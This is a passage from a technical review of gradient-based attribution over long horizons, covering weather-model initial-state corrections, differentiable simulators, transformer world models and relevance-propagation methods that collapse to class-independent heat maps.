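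The method finds growing patterns, but probably not the fastest-growing ones. H cannot have a larger singular value than P, and the method never multiplies by Pᵀ. It searches only among noise patterns and what the model turns them into, which favors the patterns that errors evolve toward, as breeding does. After 48 hours of forecast, random noise looked much like the starting singular vectors, which fits this concern. The vectors also resembled one another and grew at similar rates, which Winkler and Denhard attribute to the small number of patterns. The spectrum is therefore a poor basis for estimating how fast Pangu-Weather's gradients would collapse.

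### Correcting the starting state over 32 days

Vonich and Hakim used gradients to find the pair of starting states from which GraphCast would have best forecast the weather that followed. They ran a forecast, backpropagated its error, adjusted the pair and repeated. Descending the gradient of a long forecast directly is difficult, so they began with a two-day window and lengthened it by three days at a time, starting each stage from the previous solution. For the longest window, 32 days or 128 steps, the schedule adds up to 575 adjustments.

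With 14-day windows, they corrected 732 forecasts from 2020. The error at day ten fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 forecasts with 32-day windows, statistically detectable skill lasted 33 days and practically useful skill lasted 27.5 days. The traditional estimate of the limit for such forecasts is about two weeks.

The longest windows required double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic. Small differences between GraphCast forecasts double about once a day, so by the rounding estimate given earlier, a direction that neither grows nor shrinks would disappear from a single-precision gradient after about 23 days and from a double-precision gradient after about 53. Vonich and Hakim stopped their single-precision runs at 14 days because longer windows required ever finer adjustments.

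Hundreds of steps could have produced this success by correcting many directions, even if the gradient from day 32 alone had collapsed onto one. The short lead times contribute to every adjustment, the Jacobians change as the starting state changes, and the Adam optimizer rescales each component of the gradient separately. The success therefore doesn't establish that gradients keep many directions over 32 days.

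The final correction is an intervention that gradients helped to find, rather than a map of sensitivities. It is a finite change, and rerunning GraphCast shows its effect on the forecast. On average, the corrections strengthened the Hadley circulation, the large overturning of air in the tropics, which other studies suggest is too weak in ERA5. Adding only this average correction reduced the error by 1–2%, so most of each correction was specific to the day.

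The corrections also worked less well in another model. At day four, they reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by 21%. Some of the difference arises because Pangu-Weather takes only one of the two corrected states as input and lacks some of the variables.

The physical pattern in the average correction and the corrections' partial success in Pangu-Weather are evidence against the corrections being adversarial examples, which are inputs that exploit quirks of a network. Vonich and Hakim argue that adversarial examples are less likely because their method minimizes a loss, whereas an attack maximizes one. That argument is weak, since a targeted attack also minimizes a loss, the distance to a chosen wrong answer.

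### Error in the starting state or in the model

If we differentiate a forecast error only with respect to the starting state, we can correct only that state, even if the model caused the error. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), a November follow-up with ten-day windows, also lets the optimization change GraphCast's weights. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix.

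Across 36 starting dates, correcting only the starting state reduced the ten-day loss by 79%, correcting only the weights reduced it by 76%, and correcting both reduced it by 80%. Penalties that shifted the correction between the starting state and the weights made little difference to the forecast. The forecast error alone is therefore not enough to determine how much of it comes from the starting state.

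They used a second model, Pangu-Weather, to separate the two. The optimization kept a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. If the change improved only GraphCast's forecasts, the optimization changed GraphCast's weights instead. The table shows how much the error fell for the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather.

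| Correction | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state, no referee | 79% | 14% |
| Starting state, with referee | 31% | 21% |
| Starting state and weights, with referee | 75% | does not apply |

The referee made the starting states more useful to Pangu-Weather, which suggests that they contained less compensation for GraphCast's own errors. But they may still compensate for errors that the two models share. The weight correction is also not a clean estimate of model error. Without the matching starting state, it improved the first day's forecast by 7% but made the fifth day's 9% worse. Vonich and Hakim had interpreted the 30-day forecasts as evidence that the atmosphere is predictable for that long, but they now doubt this because some of the improvement may be overfitting.

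The gradients are also insensitive to small-scale noise in the starting state, because learned weather models remove it in their first step and it barely affects the loss. The optimization therefore does little to remove this noise, and the follow-up adds a separate penalty on roughness. The study also cites older work by Isaksen and colleagues, who found that different measures of forecast error led to very different corrections with similar benefits. A correction that improves the forecast is therefore only one possible account of what was wrong with the starting state.

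### The same objective in twelve different weathers

Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026) measured how much a gradient depends on the initial weather in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*. They used JAX-GCM, a differentiable model built on physical equations, so errors in a learned network cannot explain the results. They warmed the ocean by 4 K everywhere, then looked for the cooling in five latitude bands that would return land temperatures to normal. The gradient therefore has five components, one per band.

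They computed this gradient from twelve starting states, taken at weekly intervals from a single run. They also compared the backpropagated gradients with finite differences, which they calculated by rerunning the model with each band 1 K warmer and 1 K cooler.

| Forecast length | Angle between one run's gradient and the twelve-run mean | Median angle between backpropagation and finite differences |
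|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5.5° | 5.2° |
| 14 days | 9.0° | 7.6° |
| 28 days | 41° | 45° |

At 7 and 14 days, an optimizer following any of the twelve gradients would cool every band. At 28 days, 8 of the 12 had a negative component on at least one band, so the optimizer would warm that band.

This directly measures gradients losing reproducibility, but it doesn't test directional collapse, which concerns different outputs along the same trajectory. Dubey and colleagues kept the output fixed and changed the trajectory. The twelve gradients would disagree even if each had collapsed completely onto its run's dominant mode, because that mode depends on the weather. They could also disagree if each run kept many directions with different strengths. The measurement therefore shows that the gradient depends on the trajectory, which is compatible with collapse but isn't evidence for it.

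The set-up also hides much of the Jacobian product. The cooling acts at every step, so the gradient combines long and short horizons, and five numbers are too few to determine how many directions survive in the full atmosphere. Testing for collapse would require comparing the gradients of several unrelated objectives within each run, such as the temperatures of different continents. Dubey and colleagues used two objectives from the same starting dates, but they compared each gradient only with finite differences. The objectives also share a term, so their gradients would be similar even without collapse.

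The finite differences reveal a separate problem, because both gradients in that comparison start from the same weather. By day 28, changing a band by 1 K leads to different weather, which a derivative does not describe because it applies only to infinitesimal changes. The finite differences also become noisy, so backpropagation error does not account for all of the 45°.

A gradient that is 41° off can still help an optimizer. A small step along it reduces the loss by cos 41°, or about 75%, of the best possible amount. Dubey and colleagues averaged gradients from three slightly different starting states and updated the cooling 15 times in each segment. With 30-day segments, the noise exceeded the signal in 20 of 24 segments, yet the optimizer removed 95% of the warming over land. With 50-day segments, it removed only 46%. Success at the task is therefore weak evidence that a single gradient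 is a good explanation.

### Tracing storms back to their origins

Sensitivity maps allow a rough comparison of different outputs. In *Forecast Error Diagnostics in Neural Weather Models*, Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025) backpropagated forecast errors through ConvCastNet, a convolutional model with 12-hour steps. In forecasts of Hurricane Ian (2022) up to eight days ahead, the error around the storm was sensitive mainly to winds over the Caribbean. At 10 and 12 days, the sensitivity spread upstream to the Pacific, Asia and Europe.

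The Caribbean part of the pattern persisted and strengthened as the forecast got longer, as it would if the gradient were converging on a fixed input direction. The spread after day eight suggests the gradient had not yet settled. The result is also physically plausible, since disturbances in the jet stream travel downstream, so their origins should lie upstream.

Perkan and colleagues also computed sensitivities for errors in different latitude bands and averaged their size over three years. At eight days, moving the band north moved the sensitive regions north. Errors near the equator were sensitive to conditions in both hemispheres. This is mild evidence against complete collapse after 16 steps. With complete collapse, the different bands' maps for any given day would be proportional to one another, but their averages could still differ because each day would have a different weight in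 each map.

Perkan and colleagues replaced the model's tropical weather with ERA5 data at every forecast step. This barely improved forecasts in the middle latitudes, even though the gradients for a band around 45° north showed clear sensitivity to tropical humidity. They suggest that stronger influences from elsewhere outweigh the tropical one. Correcting a sensitive region may also help little if the model already predicts that region well. The two tests also differ because the gradients measure sensitivity only to the starting state, while the replacement changes every step.

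GraphDOP, an ECMWF model, learns directly from satellite and weather station measurements. *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) traced the predicted surface pressure over Ireland during a storm in November 2022 back to satellite measurements of humidity. For a 24-hour forecast, the important measurements lay just west of Ireland, near the storm. For 48- and 72-hour forecasts, they lay farther west, around the low-pressure systems of those earlier days. The architecture contributes to this locality because each layer can pass information only a limited distance.

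To estimate how much each measurement improved a forecast, they used a standard tool called forecast sensitivity-based observation impact. If b is what an earlier forecast predicted for the measurements, a is the measurements themselves and E is the forecast error, the estimate is

E(a) − E(b) ≈ (a − b) · ½[∇E(a) + ∇E(b)]

This amounts to integrated gradients with b as the baseline and only two points on the path. For temperatures near the Antarctic coast, the share of one type of weather balloon measurement fell from 3% at one day to 0.5% at four days, while one satellite channel rose from 2% to 3%. The model's biases also affect the scores. GraphDOP runs slightly cold over northern Canada, so accurate measurements that were colder than its forecast tended to look harmful there.

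### Checking gradients against the model and against physics

Some climate models generate a state of the atmosphere from random noise instead of stepping forward in time. Dobra, Pidstrigach and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models*, worked with cBottle, which turns noise into weather that matches given sea surface temperatures. A network u specifies how the sample X changes at each moment t of this process. The sensitivity a of the output to the sample then follows

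da/dt = −a · ∂u/∂X

which is the continuous version of multiplying by one Jacobian after another. The horizon here is the length of the generating process, not the time covered by a forecast.

Dobra and colleagues held the noise fixed, changed the ocean temperatures and dates, and compared the change in cBottle's output with the gradient's prediction. The typical error was 0.76 watts per square meter for sunlight reflected from a patch of the North Atlantic. For the global radiation balance, it was 0.47, or 0.07 after averaging over each year. The gradients therefore describe cBottle reasonably well, but cBottle may still be wrong about the Pacific, because its sensitivity to temperatures there was 10 to 100 times as large as in physics-based models.

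A controlled experiment with known physics makes these questions easier to separate. In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained four networks to imitate a simulated fluid heated from below. To explain the temperature of a small region 20 steps ahead, they computed the networks' gradients and compared them with the simulation's adjoint using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two gradients point in the same direction.

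| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Mean cosine similarity to the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | about 0.3 |

All four networks kept their average forecast error below about 12% over 100 steps. The Swin Transformer forecast well, but its sensitivity map had patches of mixed sign where the true map had one continuous band. These patches do not resemble a shared dominant mode. When Chen and colleagues made finite changes to the starting state, each network responded much as its own gradient predicted. The gradients therefore faithfully explained networks that had learned the wrong dependencies.

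A network's forecast skill may not indicate where the errors in its sensitivities are small. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network on Lorenz-63, a classic chaotic system of three equations. The network predicted the state a quarter of a time unit ahead with a typical error of 0.67%, but its sensitivities could differ most from those of the equations in the states where it forecast best.

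## Agents trained through simulators and world models, where large gradients carry little information

An agent in a simulator chooses an action and collects a reward at each step. If the simulator is differentiable, the gradient of the total reward with respect to an early action can be used to attribute the outcome to that action. Researchers also train agents with this gradient, so they have studied closely when it stops being useful. Agents built on language models act by writing text, which the gradient does not pass through, so tracing their failures requires other methods.

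The state follows s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)), and the total reward is the sum of r(s(t)) over all steps. A small change in the action a(k) changes the next state by B(k) = ∂f/∂a(k) times that amount, and the state Jacobians J(t) = ∂s(t)/∂s(t−1) carry the change forward. The attribution of a(k) is therefore

B(k)ᵀ [∇r(s(k+1)) + J(k+2)ᵀ∇r(s(k+2)) + J(k+2)ᵀJ(k+3)ᵀ∇r(s(k+3)) + ⋯]

If the products grow, the last rewards tend to dominate the sum. If they shrink, the first ones do.

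The Jacobians depend on whether we hold later actions fixed or let them react to changes in the state. Suppose the state is one number with s(t+1) = 1.1s(t) + a(t), and a controller sets a(t) = −0.3s(t). With the later actions held fixed, a small push to the state grows 117-fold in 50 steps. If the controller reacts, each step multiplies the push by 0.8, and only about 0.00001 of it is left after 50 steps. Both attributions are correct, but training a policy, a rule that computes actions from states, requires the one that includes reactions. We multiply each action's attribution by that action's derivative with respect to the policy's parameters, then add up the results.

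### One run and the average of many runs

*PIPPS* (Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2018) studied a cart that must swing up a pendulum and balance it. Each episode lasts three seconds with ten decisions per second, so the horizon is only 30 steps. A probabilistic model learned from earlier trials simulates many random trajectories. The usual "pathwise" gradient holds the random numbers fixed, differentiates the cost of each trajectory and averages the results.

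They shifted the policy's parameters along a fixed direction and computed this gradient from 1,000 trajectories at each point. Its variance was about 400,000 times as large at one end of the range as at the other, so an accurate estimate at the high-variance end would have required some 400 million trajectories. They used the same random numbers at every point, so each gradient was the exact derivative of the average cost of those 1,000 trajectories. That average has such fine ripples that its slope at a point indicates almost nothing about the trend. Finite differences over larger distances and a different kind of estimate both indicated that the true expected cost is smooth.

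This other kind of estimate, the likelihood-ratio gradient, differentiates the probability of each single step and multiplies the result by the cost that follows, without chaining Jacobians across steps. Parmas and colleagues also combined the two kinds of estimate in an algorithm called total propagation. At each step of the backward pass, it weights the two estimates by the inverse of their variances and passes the combined estimate to the step before. It can therefore use pathwise gradients over short stretches where they are still accurate. The table shows how often agents learned the tasks with 300 trajectories per estimate.

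| Task | Pathwise | Likelihood ratio | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, 1% of standard noise variance | 69% | 57% | 82% |
| Cart-pole, standard noise | 74% | 96% | 99% |
| Cart-pole, 16 times the noise variance | 11% | 45% | 40% |
| Balancing a unicycle | 80% | 47% | 94% |

The pathwise gradient did well in several of these tasks because its variance explodes only in some regions of parameter space. The likelihood-ratio gradient is weaker when there is little noise, because it relies on differences between trajectories.

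Parmas and colleagues write that the direction of the gradient becomes "essentially random", which is different from directional collapse. The cart has a single control, the force that pushes it left or right, so the attribution of one action is one number, and only its sign and size can vary between trajectories. In a robot with many motors, each trajectory's gradient could collapse onto that trajectory's dominant mode and still point in a different direction from the others, as could have happened in the climate runs from twelve starting states.

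A formula from Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, makes the difference between ripples and trend concrete. With the ripple's frequency set to 20, it is

ℓ(x) = 0.1 sin(20x) + (x/10)² + 0.1

If we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to x, the ripples cancel almost perfectly in the average of ℓ, whose slope at x = 5 is 0.1. The derivative at a single point, however, can be anything from −1.9 to 2.1, so estimating the slope with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 20,000 derivatives. Correlating the noise with the values of ℓ alone gives the same precision with about 760 samples. When the ripples are slow, the derivative method needs fewer samples than the value-based one.

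The pathwise gradient is a correct attribution for an infinitesimal change to one particular run. Someone who asks why an agent failed usually wants to know what a noticeably different action would have done, or what the action does on average, and the gradient may not resemble either.

### The Ant and the Jacobian spectrum

Metz and colleagues found the same problem in Ant, a standard task in the Brax physics simulator in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. They used double-precision arithmetic and Brax's default neural network policy, which chooses actions partly at random. With the random numbers fixed, the loss varied smoothly with the parameters over a few simulation steps but became very jagged over more steps. Averaging the loss over many random seeds made it smooth again.

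They then computed gradients with different seeds at several parameter values. The variance of these gradients grew exponentially with the number of simulated steps. Averaging N gradients reduces the standard error only by a factor of √N, so the number of runs needed also grows exponentially.

They argue that the spectrum of the step Jacobian determines whether gradients are usable. In their account, if its largest eigenvalue is typically above one, nearby trajectories diverge and the product of Jacobians explodes. If all eigenvalues are below one in size, the system is stable and the product is well behaved. This is a useful first check, but like the eigenvalue condition for recurrent networks, it can fail when the Jacobian changes between steps. For example, if the Jacobian alternates between the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) and the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0), all the eigenvalues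 are zero at every step, yet every two steps multiply a change in one of the coordinates by four. The largest Lyapunov exponent avoids this error because it measures the growth rate of the product itself. When it is positive, gradients explode, as Mikhaeil and colleagues proved for recurrent networks.

The growth of gradient variance in Ant doesn't show whether the gradients also collapsed, because Metz and colleagues compared different runs with the same loss rather than different rewards within the same run.

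Chaos also depends on the region. In another experiment, Metz and colleagues differentiated through an optimizer that packs disks of two sizes into a box. From random starting positions, tiny changes led to different packings and the gradients were unusable, but earlier work that started near a stable packing did not have this problem. In a third experiment, they differentiated through the training of a small network by a learned optimizer. They chose the starting point and direction from ten candidates to show the instability, and many other directions were flat.

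### When random trials beat derivatives

Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, compared the two ways of estimating the same smoothed gradient. Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise w(t) with standard deviation σ to every action. If C is the total cost of a noisy run and b is the cost of the run without noise, the estimate for action a(k) that uses no simulator derivatives is the average over runs of

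(C − b) w(k) / σ²

This is attribution by intervention. An action gets a large score if runs in which the noise increased it consistently cost more.

With N runs, H steps and n noise components per step, they prove that the variance of the corresponding policy gradient is at most

(B²D²/N) · (Hn/σ²)

where B bounds the total cost and D bounds the derivative of the action with respect to the policy's parameters. No derivative of the simulator appears in the bound, so chaos can't make it explode. The estimate is still expensive when there are many actions or little noise, and B itself usually grows with the horizon because costs add up.

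For a chaotic double pendulum, gradient estimates from derivatives had lower variance than estimates from random trials over short horizons, but higher variance over long ones. Stiff contact had a similar effect without chaos. In one task, a block had to push another block to a target within 200 steps, with the contact modeled as a spring. Derivatives gave better results when the spring constant was 10, and random trials gave better results when it was 1,000.

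Discontinuities are worse because they can make a wrong gradient look reliable. Suppose a thrown ball either clears a wall or doesn't, so the outcome jumps from 0 to 1 at some speed. If the speed is noisy, the average outcome rises smoothly with the mean speed, but the derivative of each throw's outcome is zero. Averaging these derivatives therefore gives an estimate of zero with zero variance, however many throws we use.

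Replacing the jump with a steep ramp doesn't help much in practice. If the outcome rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.01, and the noise is centered on the ramp with standard deviation 1, the true slope of the average is 0.4. The derivative is 100 on the ramp and zero elsewhere. Only about one sample in 250 lands on the ramp, so in about two-thirds of attempts, all of a hundred samples miss it and give a derivative of zero. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. It is a statistical version of the saturated tanh unit from the first section.

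Their remedy is to mix the estimate based on derivatives with the one based on random trials. The weights minimize the measured variance, subject to a limit on how far the mixture may move from the random-trial estimate. In a tennis-like game with a 200-step horizon, policies trained on derivatives alone missed many balls, while those trained on random trials or the mixture returned balls from a range of starting positions.

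### Correct derivatives that do not help

*Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of differentiable simulators, distinguishes several reasons why an exact gradient can be useless. It includes experiments on a chain of masses joined by springs, which is simple enough to check by hand.

Shu and colleagues launched the chain between two walls many times, at speeds that differed by about a millionth. The spread of the gradients grew about seventyfold between 40 and 1,300 steps. With one wall, the chain bounced once and flew off, and the spread stayed flat. They did not measure a Lyapunov exponent and do not call the two-wall case chaotic. If a launch was too slow to reach the wall, the derivative of the contact energy with respect to the speed was exactly zero.

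Rounding errors caused a subtler failure. The gradient with respect to the springs' stiffnesses should be nearly the same in single and double precision. It was over 20 steps, but the two gradients were 38° apart after 80 steps and about 61° apart after 320. The losses differed by only about 0.02%, and the size of the gradient looked normal. Computing the trajectory in double precision and only the sensitivities in single precision removed the disagreement. The cause was therefore tiny errors in the forward trajectory, which moved the points at which the Jacobians were evaluated, and not the loss of directions to rounding during multiplication described earlier for long Jacobian products.

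The usefulness of a gradient also depends on the task. Simulators often solve each step's equations only approximately, with a few sweeps of an iterative solver. Some then return the derivative of the exact solution instead of the derivative of the sweeps they ran. With two sweeps, these gradients typically differed in direction by about 60°. In a fitting task whose target came from the same two-sweep solver, they left 1.3% and 2.1% of the initial loss, with no reliable difference over 40 random problems. When the target came from a fully converged solver, the derivative of the sweeps left 0.4% of the loss, while the derivative of the exact solution left 89%. Successful optimization is therefore weak evidence that a gradient is right, as in the weather models, and optimization can fail even with an accurate gradient.

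The evidence on how to handle variance is still mixed. Shu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Onoda and colleagues on standard robotics tasks, in which weighting the estimates by their variance at each step mattered more than detecting the bias that Suh and colleagues warn about. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (Aditya, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) averages over nearby states only when a foot hits the ground hard. At those moments, the simulator runs several slightly perturbed copies of the robot for a short time and continues from their average state. Policies trained this way performed dynamic motions on a real Unitree G1 humanoid without further training. The averaging changes the forward simulation as well as the gradient, so the resulting attribution describes the smoothed simulator.

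### Detours through predicted states

When no differentiable simulator is available, an agent can learn a world model, a network that predicts future states, and differentiate through it. *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Ma, Ni and colleagues, 2024) explains why gradients can still explode when the world model is a transformer, even though attention connects the latest prediction directly to an action hundreds of steps earlier.

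The usual transformer world model takes the whole history of states and actions as input:

ŝ(t+1) = h(ŝ(1), …, ŝ(t), a(1), …, a(t))

Every state in this history after the first is the model's own prediction. An early action therefore affects a late state both directly and through every combination of the predicted states in between. Ma and colleagues call these indirect routes circuitous gradient paths. Backpropagation sums over all the paths, so the long ones still contribute even when there is a short one.

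They prove an upper bound on the policy gradient that grows as Lᴴ, where L bounds the derivative of a prediction with respect to any earlier state and H is the horizon. The bound is too low when L is below one. Suppose the states are single numbers and each prediction has derivative L with respect to every earlier state. Summed over all paths, an action's effect then grows by a factor of 1 + L at every step after the first. With L = 0.1, it grows about 107-fold over 50 steps. Their qualitative conclusion that a well-behaved transformer can still produce exploding gradients therefore holds more widely than the bound suggests.

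Their alternative, an actions world model, predicts each state from the starting state and the actions alone:

ŝ(t+1) = g(s(1), a(1), …, a(t))

The model's predictions are never fed back as inputs, so the gradient from a reward to an action passes through the network once. For a single self-attention layer, the policy gradient provably grows at most as H³, where H is the horizon. Leaving out the states does not by itself prevent exploding gradients, because if g is a recurrent network, the gradient still passes through its hidden state at every step and can grow exponentially. Differentiating through an ordinary simulator is equivalent to using such a network with the simulator as its recurrent step.

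In one experiment, an agent must push a block so that it bounces off a wall and stops at a target. The block's velocity reverses abruptly at the wall, but its final position depends smoothly on the push. The actions model predicted the final reward accurately, while the models that fed predicted states back in accumulated large errors. In another experiment, an action sets the starting angle of a double pendulum. The true gradient and the history-based transformer's gradient both grew exponentially with the horizon, but the actions transformer's gradient stayed stable. Policies trained through the actions transformer did better than those trained through the simulator. On eight control tasks from the Myriad collection, it was the only world model that remained reliable beyond about 100 steps.

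Ma and colleagues held later actions fixed when differentiating and found that including the policy's reactions made no difference to performance. Their theory covers deterministic systems, and their tasks have few dimensions.

In the pendulum result, the true sensitivity to the starting angle explodes, so the stable gradient misrepresents how the simulator responds to infinitesimal changes. It can still describe the effect of realistic changes better than the true gradient does, because the network has learned a smooth approximation to the jagged relationship between action and reward. This mismatch makes the gradient useful here, whereas in the fluid experiment of Chen and colleagues it was a flaw in smooth networks that forecast well but had the wrong sensitivities. We could test the attribution by rerunning the simulator with a realistically different action.

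### Distant gradients with little signal

Even without chaos, a distant gradient can be large and mostly noise. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Distant Gradients Need Not Be Reliable*, analyze networks that forecast many steps ahead by feeding on their own predictions. The error of a distant forecast is b + η, where b is the part that a better model could remove and η comes from random events that nobody could have predicted from the information available. If Φ is the Jacobian product from an early step to the forecast, backpropagation gives

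Φᵀ(b + η) = Φᵀb + Φᵀη

The product amplifies the noise along with the signal. If it has also collapsed onto one direction, both terms are multiples of v₁, and the gradient preserves only their combined coefficient, u₁·b + u₁·η. No later processing of that gradient can separate the signal from the noise.

The signal-to-noise ratio falls because more distant outcomes depend more on chance. Amplification alone does not lower it. Zhao and colleagues measured this effect by simulating eight independent quantities. Each step multiplies a quantity by a fixed factor, which is between 0.9 and 0.995 in magnitude and sometimes negative, and adds fresh noise. For a quantity with a factor of 0.9, noise accounts for 19% of the variance one step ahead and 88% ten steps ahead.

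One experiment ran a trained network from a fixed state, drew 64 random futures and computed the gradient of the forecast error with respect to the network's weights for each future. The signal is the average gradient over futures, and the noise is the deviation from that average. Gradients from later forecast steps were larger and had a lower signal-to-noise ratio. After step 24 of 32, each additional step added more noise than signal to the total gradient.

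The correction acts on residual blocks, which compute y = x + F(x). Backpropagation normally turns an incoming gradient v into v + Jᵀv, where J is the Jacobian of F. Zhao and colleagues replace this with

αv + mJᵀv

and choose weights α and m between 0 and 1 for every layer and forecast step. The forward computation doesn't change. With a single path, the best weight is P/(P + R), where P is the power of the signal and R that of the noise. If the noise has three times the power of the signal, the weight is 0.25, and the expected squared error of the gradient falls from 3 to 0.75 in units of P. With two paths, the weights also depend on how the signals and noises in them are correlated.

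P and R cannot be identified from the gradients alone, because different splits can produce exactly the same distribution. The method therefore needs a model of the noise. One version uses the network's recent forecast errors, after subtracting their mean, and another uses knowledge of the particular system. In the simulated system, the weights reduced the error of the gradients passing through the blocks to 52% of its usual value. Weights based on the true noise process reduced it to 35%.

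The weighted gradient would be misleading as an explanation of a finished network. If both weights in a block are 0.5, an input that affects the output only through that block gets half the score its true effect warrants.

Training with the weights reduced forecast error by 5.2% to 13.8% compared with ordinary backpropagation on four datasets: a simulated equation with a time delay (Mackey–Glass), two sets of electricity transformer measurements, and a simulated shear flow. In all four, the system's past predicts its future well and outside influences matter little. Cutting the gradient after a fixed number of steps did worse on three of the four. On the shear flow, clipping the gradient or penalizing large Jacobians worked about as well as the weights.

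The true signal in real data is unknown, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether a small step along each distant gradient would improve forecasts on new examples. On most datasets, the gradients grew with distance while their usefulness fluctuated or turned negative. But on weather data and one of the transformer datasets, the growing gradients remained mostly useful, so size and distance are not enough to identify a bad gradient.

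The weights made little difference for weather data and electrical recordings from inside the brain, and they made forecasts worse for brain scans of people watching films. They also increased the error by 7.9% on NARMA, a simulated system driven by an outside input. The noise model probably treated predictable effects of the input as noise, so the weights suppressed useful gradients. To test this explanation, Zhao and colleagues added a strong observed input to the Mackey–Glass equation, and the 5.2% improvement became a 7.7% deterioration.

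## Backpropagation rules that provably lose the output they explain

Zhao and colleagues altered backpropagation to train better forecasters. Other researchers alter it to get cleaner explanations, because the plain gradient of a deep image classifier often looks like noise. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) showed in *When Explanations Lie* that most of these altered rules give nearly the same heat map for every class, so a map for "cat" cannot show why the network preferred "cat" to "dog".

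Many of them rely on the z⁺ rule, which starts with the score of the chosen class and passes it down as relevance, counting only positive contributions. If hⱼ is the activity of a lower unit and wᵢⱼ its weight into an upper unit i, the lower unit receives the share

[wᵢⱼhⱼ]⁺ / Σₖ [wᵢₖhₖ]⁺

of the upper unit's relevance, where [x]⁺ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses this rule in its α1β0 version, as do Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation. The shares in each layer form a matrix Z with no negative entries, and each of its columns adds up to one. The heat map is the product of these matrices, applied to a vector that selects the class.

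### Products of non-negative matrices

Suppose every layer has two units and the same matrix Z, with rows (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6). The relevance for "cat" starts as (1, 0) and the relevance for "dog" as (0, 1).

| Layers back | "Cat" | "Dog" | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) | 33° |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 10° |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 3° |
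| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) | 0.3° |

The difference between the classes shrinks by a factor of 0.3 per layer, which is the smaller eigenvalue of Z.

The theorem of Sixt and colleagues covers matrices that vary from layer to layer. Let A₁, A₂, … be non-negative matrices of bounded size that converge to a limit. If the limit has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns, the product A₁A₂A₃⋯ converges to a rank-one matrix, cγᵀ. Multiplying any vector by this matrix gives a multiple of c, so the choice of class can change only the strength and sign of the attribution map, as with a fully collapsed gradient.

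In the geometric proof, the columns of A₁ span a cone of non-negative directions. Each column of A₁A₂ is a non-negative mixture of the columns of A₁, so it lies inside that cone, and every further multiplication narrows the cone until only one direction is left. This argument covers only the directions of the columns, and the entries of the product could still grow without limit, except under the z⁺ rule, where each column sums to one.

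The orthogonality condition matters for image networks. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if no row is nonzero in both, which here means that two upper units send relevance to entirely different lower units. A convolution with a 1×1 kernel treats each image position separately, so relevance converges within each position but doesn't spread between positions. Overlapping 3×3 kernels mix neighbouring positions, but more slowly than a fully connected layer does.

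Sixt and colleagues also simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, because a theorem about infinite products doesn't determine what happens in sixteen layers. The non-negative chains converged exponentially and reached the limit of floating-point precision after seven multiplications.

### Which methods collapse

PatternNet collapses for a different reason. It replaces each weight vector w with an estimate of the signal that the unit detects,

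a = Cw / (wᵀCw)

where C is the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. Multiplying by C pulls every vector toward the leading principal component, so all the units in a layer end up with similar patterns. In almost every VGG-16 layer, the largest singular value of the pattern matrix was more than six times the second.

Sixt and colleagues ran three tests, using 200 images for each network. In one, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical maps. The methods that collapse scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In another, they replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and checked whether the map changed. This test separated the methods into the same two groups.

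The most direct test, cosine similarity convergence, keeps the weights unchanged. Like the test proposed earlier for directional collapse of the gradient, it backpropagates two random vectors from a late layer and measures the angle between them.

| Method | Backward pass | Collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Exact gradient | No |
| LRP α1β0, Deep Taylor Decomposition | Positive contributions only | Yes |
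| LRP α2β1 | Positive contributions count double | Yes |
| PatternNet | Estimated signals replace weights | Yes |
| Guided Backpropagation | Negative gradients set to zero at each layer | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | Differences from a reference input | No |

The collapsing methods reached a cosine of at least 0.99, with the partial exception of α5β4, a version of LRP that gives negative contributions much more weight. It converged less in VGG-16, but its maps were noisy. Even in a six-layer network, the median cosine for α1β0 was above 0.999999.

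DeepLIFT also separates positive from negative contributions, but negative relevance that passes through a negative weight becomes positive again. When Sixt and colleagues stopped the two from mixing in this way, DeepLIFT collapsed too, which is good evidence that the lost signs cause the collapse.

### One network with two backward passes

An exact gradient collapses because of the network itself, whose Jacobians determine how small changes propagate. The z⁺ rule can collapse even in a network whose gradients remain distinct.

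For example, let each layer have two ReLU units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. The upper first unit adds 0.7 of the lower first unit and 0.3 of the second. The upper second unit adds 0.6 of the second and subtracts 0.4 of the first. Biases, which receive no relevance, keep both activities at 1. Going back one layer, the gradient and the z⁺ rule use the matrices

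gradient: (0.7, −0.4) and (0.3, 0.6)

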